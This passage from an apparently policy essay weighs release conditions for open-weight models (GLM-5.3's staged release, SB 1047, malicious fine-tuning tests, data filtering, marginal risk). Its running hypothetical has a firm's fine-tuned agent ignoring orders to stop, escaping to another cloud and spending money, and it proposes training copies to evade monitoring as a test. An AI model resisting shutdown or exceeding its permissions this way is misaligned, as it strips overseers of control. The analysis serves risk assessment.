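| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, gated downloads, or hosted access while the developer evaluates a full release |
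| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular danger | Suspended or postponed until the developer evaluates the model again |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open models. In a staged release, the developer loses control over access and use at the last stage. Before then, the developer should be satisfied that the model is acceptably safe without that control, which is close to the test for the green zone. Z.AI's model card doesn't make the case that GLM-5.3 is acceptably safe without it.

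If a developer discovers that a model it has released belongs in the red zone, only other people can still act, for example by improving defences. GLM-5.3 had been downloaded 94,403 times by September 2, according to noze.

Z.AI attached one condition that continues after the release. A company that sells access to hosted models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must pass a Z.AI security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. The condition covers the largest cloud companies, which are probably better than most at monitoring customers, but exempts small hosts. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version that Z.AI released under a standard open-source licence at about the same time. Flash had more than four times as many downloads as GLM-5.3 by September 2.

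### SB 1047 and responsibility for derivatives

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing "critical harm", and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. One kind of critical harm was close to loss of control. It involved a model acting with limited human oversight and causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it.

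The bill was much clearer than SB 53 about who was responsible for a modified copy. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with less than 3×10^25 operations, the original developer remained responsible. Someone who used at least that many, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. The five-person firm used 6×10^19 operations, so it would have needed 500,000 times as many to become responsible. The original developer also remained responsible if someone combined a covered model with other software, such as an agent scaffold.

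Open-source developers objected that they couldn't control what strangers did with their models, so a cautious company might stop releasing weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others warned that the bill would damage open-source development and academic research.

Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee. That is a fair answer for predictable changes, because a developer can test before release how easily fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. The objection is stronger when the danger comes from something the developer couldn't foresee, such as the model's access to a particular firm's payment card. Wiener also amended the bill so that the duty to be able to shut down a model applied only to copies the developer controlled. This removed an impossible requirement, but the duty wouldn't have covered an escaped copy of an open model.

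Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply regardless of whether people used a system in high-risk settings.

Later models support Newsom's point about size. GLM-5.3 has 40 billion active parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations. It is almost certainly below that. But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no express duty to prevent harm from derivatives.

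### Testing after worst-case fine-tuning

A developer can estimate how dangerous other people could make its model by trying to make it dangerous itself. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models on August 5, 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in two fields. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on hacking puzzles.

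The resulting models still performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" level of danger in the company's safety framework. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Tse and colleagues would require worst-case fine-tuning tests before any open release their framework covers. They would also test other changes, such as merging and compressing models. The results depend on how well the testers train the model and on the methods available at the time. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, and it would have been hard to predict from that result that Z.AI would more than double the score about two months later without changing the base model. A developer should therefore leave a margin for later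 improvements in training.

Both fields OpenAI chose concern misuse. Developers could apply the same method to loss of control by training a copy of the model to replicate itself or evade monitoring, then measuring how well it does. This would show how capable an escaped agent might be, but not how often the model ignores its owner's instructions after a firm has fine-tuned it on routine data such as invoices.

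A developer could do this by fine-tuning 20 copies on different sets of ordinary business data and interrupting each one 600 times during a task. At the earlier estimate of $7 a test, this would cost $84,000, or 0.4% of the $21 million that computing for the original training run of the firm's model would cost. If 1,000 firms each tested their own copy instead, they would spend $4.2 million in total. The developer's tests would still miss problems caused by a particular firm's scaffold, but requiring them before release is reasonable because one set would help every firm.

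### Filtering the training data

Another condition would require developers to remove dangerous material before training. The main evidence that this works comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. A list of terms flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier then selected which to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to training compute and didn't noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

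O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this substantially, outperforming existing safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. But the largest attack used only about 1.2×10^19 operations by the rule of thumb C = 6ND, which would cost about $9 at Heim and Koessler's prices. The experiment shows that a small amount of fine-tuning doesn't easily restore the knowledge, but a well-funded group might still succeed.

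The filtered models could also use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool can find documents. Tse and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. The alternative is to try to make a finished model forget, but they cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for doing this.

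Developers can also try to influence a model's behaviour through its training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding more documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. This addresses loss of control more directly than removing knowledge, which doesn't determine whether an agent obeys an order to stop. However, narrow fine-tuning still made such models misaligned.

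Encryption could in principle help after a model escapes. Tse and colleagues describe early research on weights that run only after an authorised decryption step. If the five-person firm's model had worked this way, somebody might have been able to stop the copy at the second cloud company from running by refusing authorisation. Nobody has demonstrated this method on a frontier model. It would also let the developer, or whoever held the keys, control who could run the model, and many people choose open models to avoid that control.

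### Marginal risk

How strict release conditions should be depends partly on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that of existing tools. Publishing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. Tse and colleagues would require the most intensive testing and an outside audit for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, standardised tests for one that matches them, and lighter checks for one that is well behind.

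There are reasonable baselines for hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, leading open models were four to seven months behind leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems.

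Comparing open models with closed ones can understate the effect of releasing the weights, because no provider can cut off someone who runs a model privately. Cornelißen makes such a comparison, pointing out that an attacker who can afford the hardware for GLM-5.3, which takes up 217 gigabytes even in its most compressed form, could have paid $20 for access to a hosted model.

Small increases in risk can also accumulate if each developer compares its model only with the previous release. Ten releases that each raised a risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the cumulative trend as well as each release.

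Marginal risk has to be assessed differently for accidents than for attacks. An attacker can replace one model with another of similar ability, so releasing the second may add little risk. But if one of two equally capable models ignores 1 in 1,000 orders to stop and the other ignores 5 in 1,000, a firm that chooses the second will have five times as many failures. Judged by tests of hacking ability, the marginal risk of releasing that model would be close to zero.

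### Delay, openness and release from other countries

Supporters of conditions don't necessarily want to keep models closed. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue for evaluations suited to open models in *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (June 2026), and Tse and colleagues adopt this position. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026. Tse and colleagues cite it in support of gradual release, which lets developers and defenders watch how people use a model before the next stage.

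Z.AI argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have strong defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control them (Baptista and Chen). The company says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert considers this a weakness in the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

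Lambert's point is less informative about accidents, which a firm may never notice or report. For accidents, the irreversibility of release is a stronger reason for caution. An unnecessary three-month delay deprives users of three months of benefits, whereas copies of a model that often ignores orders to stop can keep running for years after release. This difference supports a delay when the developer has a specific test to finish, but it would also justify waiting forever if nobody had to say what evidence would be enough.

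The most practical objection to legal conditions is that developers can release models from somewhere else. If California had banned the release of a model, a company in Beijing could still have published a similar one, and Californians could have downloaded it. A strict rule might increase risk if it moved users from a carefully tested American model to a less tested foreign one. The EU's rules reduce this problem by applying to any company that places a model on the EU market, but they don't stop a developer from publishing only outside the EU.

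Conditions are easier to defend if they place little burden on developers. Z.AI's two-week delay shows that a company outside the United States will sometimes accept one voluntarily. Required shutdown tests costing $84,000 would give a developer much less reason to move than open-ended responsibility for every derivative. Governments could also agree on the same tests, so that developers would gain nothing by moving.

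### The five-person firm's download

SB 1047 would not have covered the five-person firm's model because training it took 3×10^25 operations, which was below the bill's threshold. If the threshold had been lower, the original developer would have remained responsible for the firm's derivative. The developer might have tested ordinary fine-tuning more carefully, or not published its model. The firm would have had no new duties.

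A staged release like GLM-5.3's would have protected the firm only during the hosted stage. Once the weights were public, the firm could have downloaded the model and built the same agent. A gated download wouldn't have stopped the firm either, because a small business processing invoices would pass almost any reasonable vetting.

Data filtering and a worst-case hacking test would have done little to prevent the escape. A model card reporting how often ordinary fine-tuned copies ignored orders to stop would have helped the firm more. The developer could also have supplied a scaffold that blocked purchases by default. The firm could have replaced that scaffold with its own, but someone would have had to decide to remove the limit.
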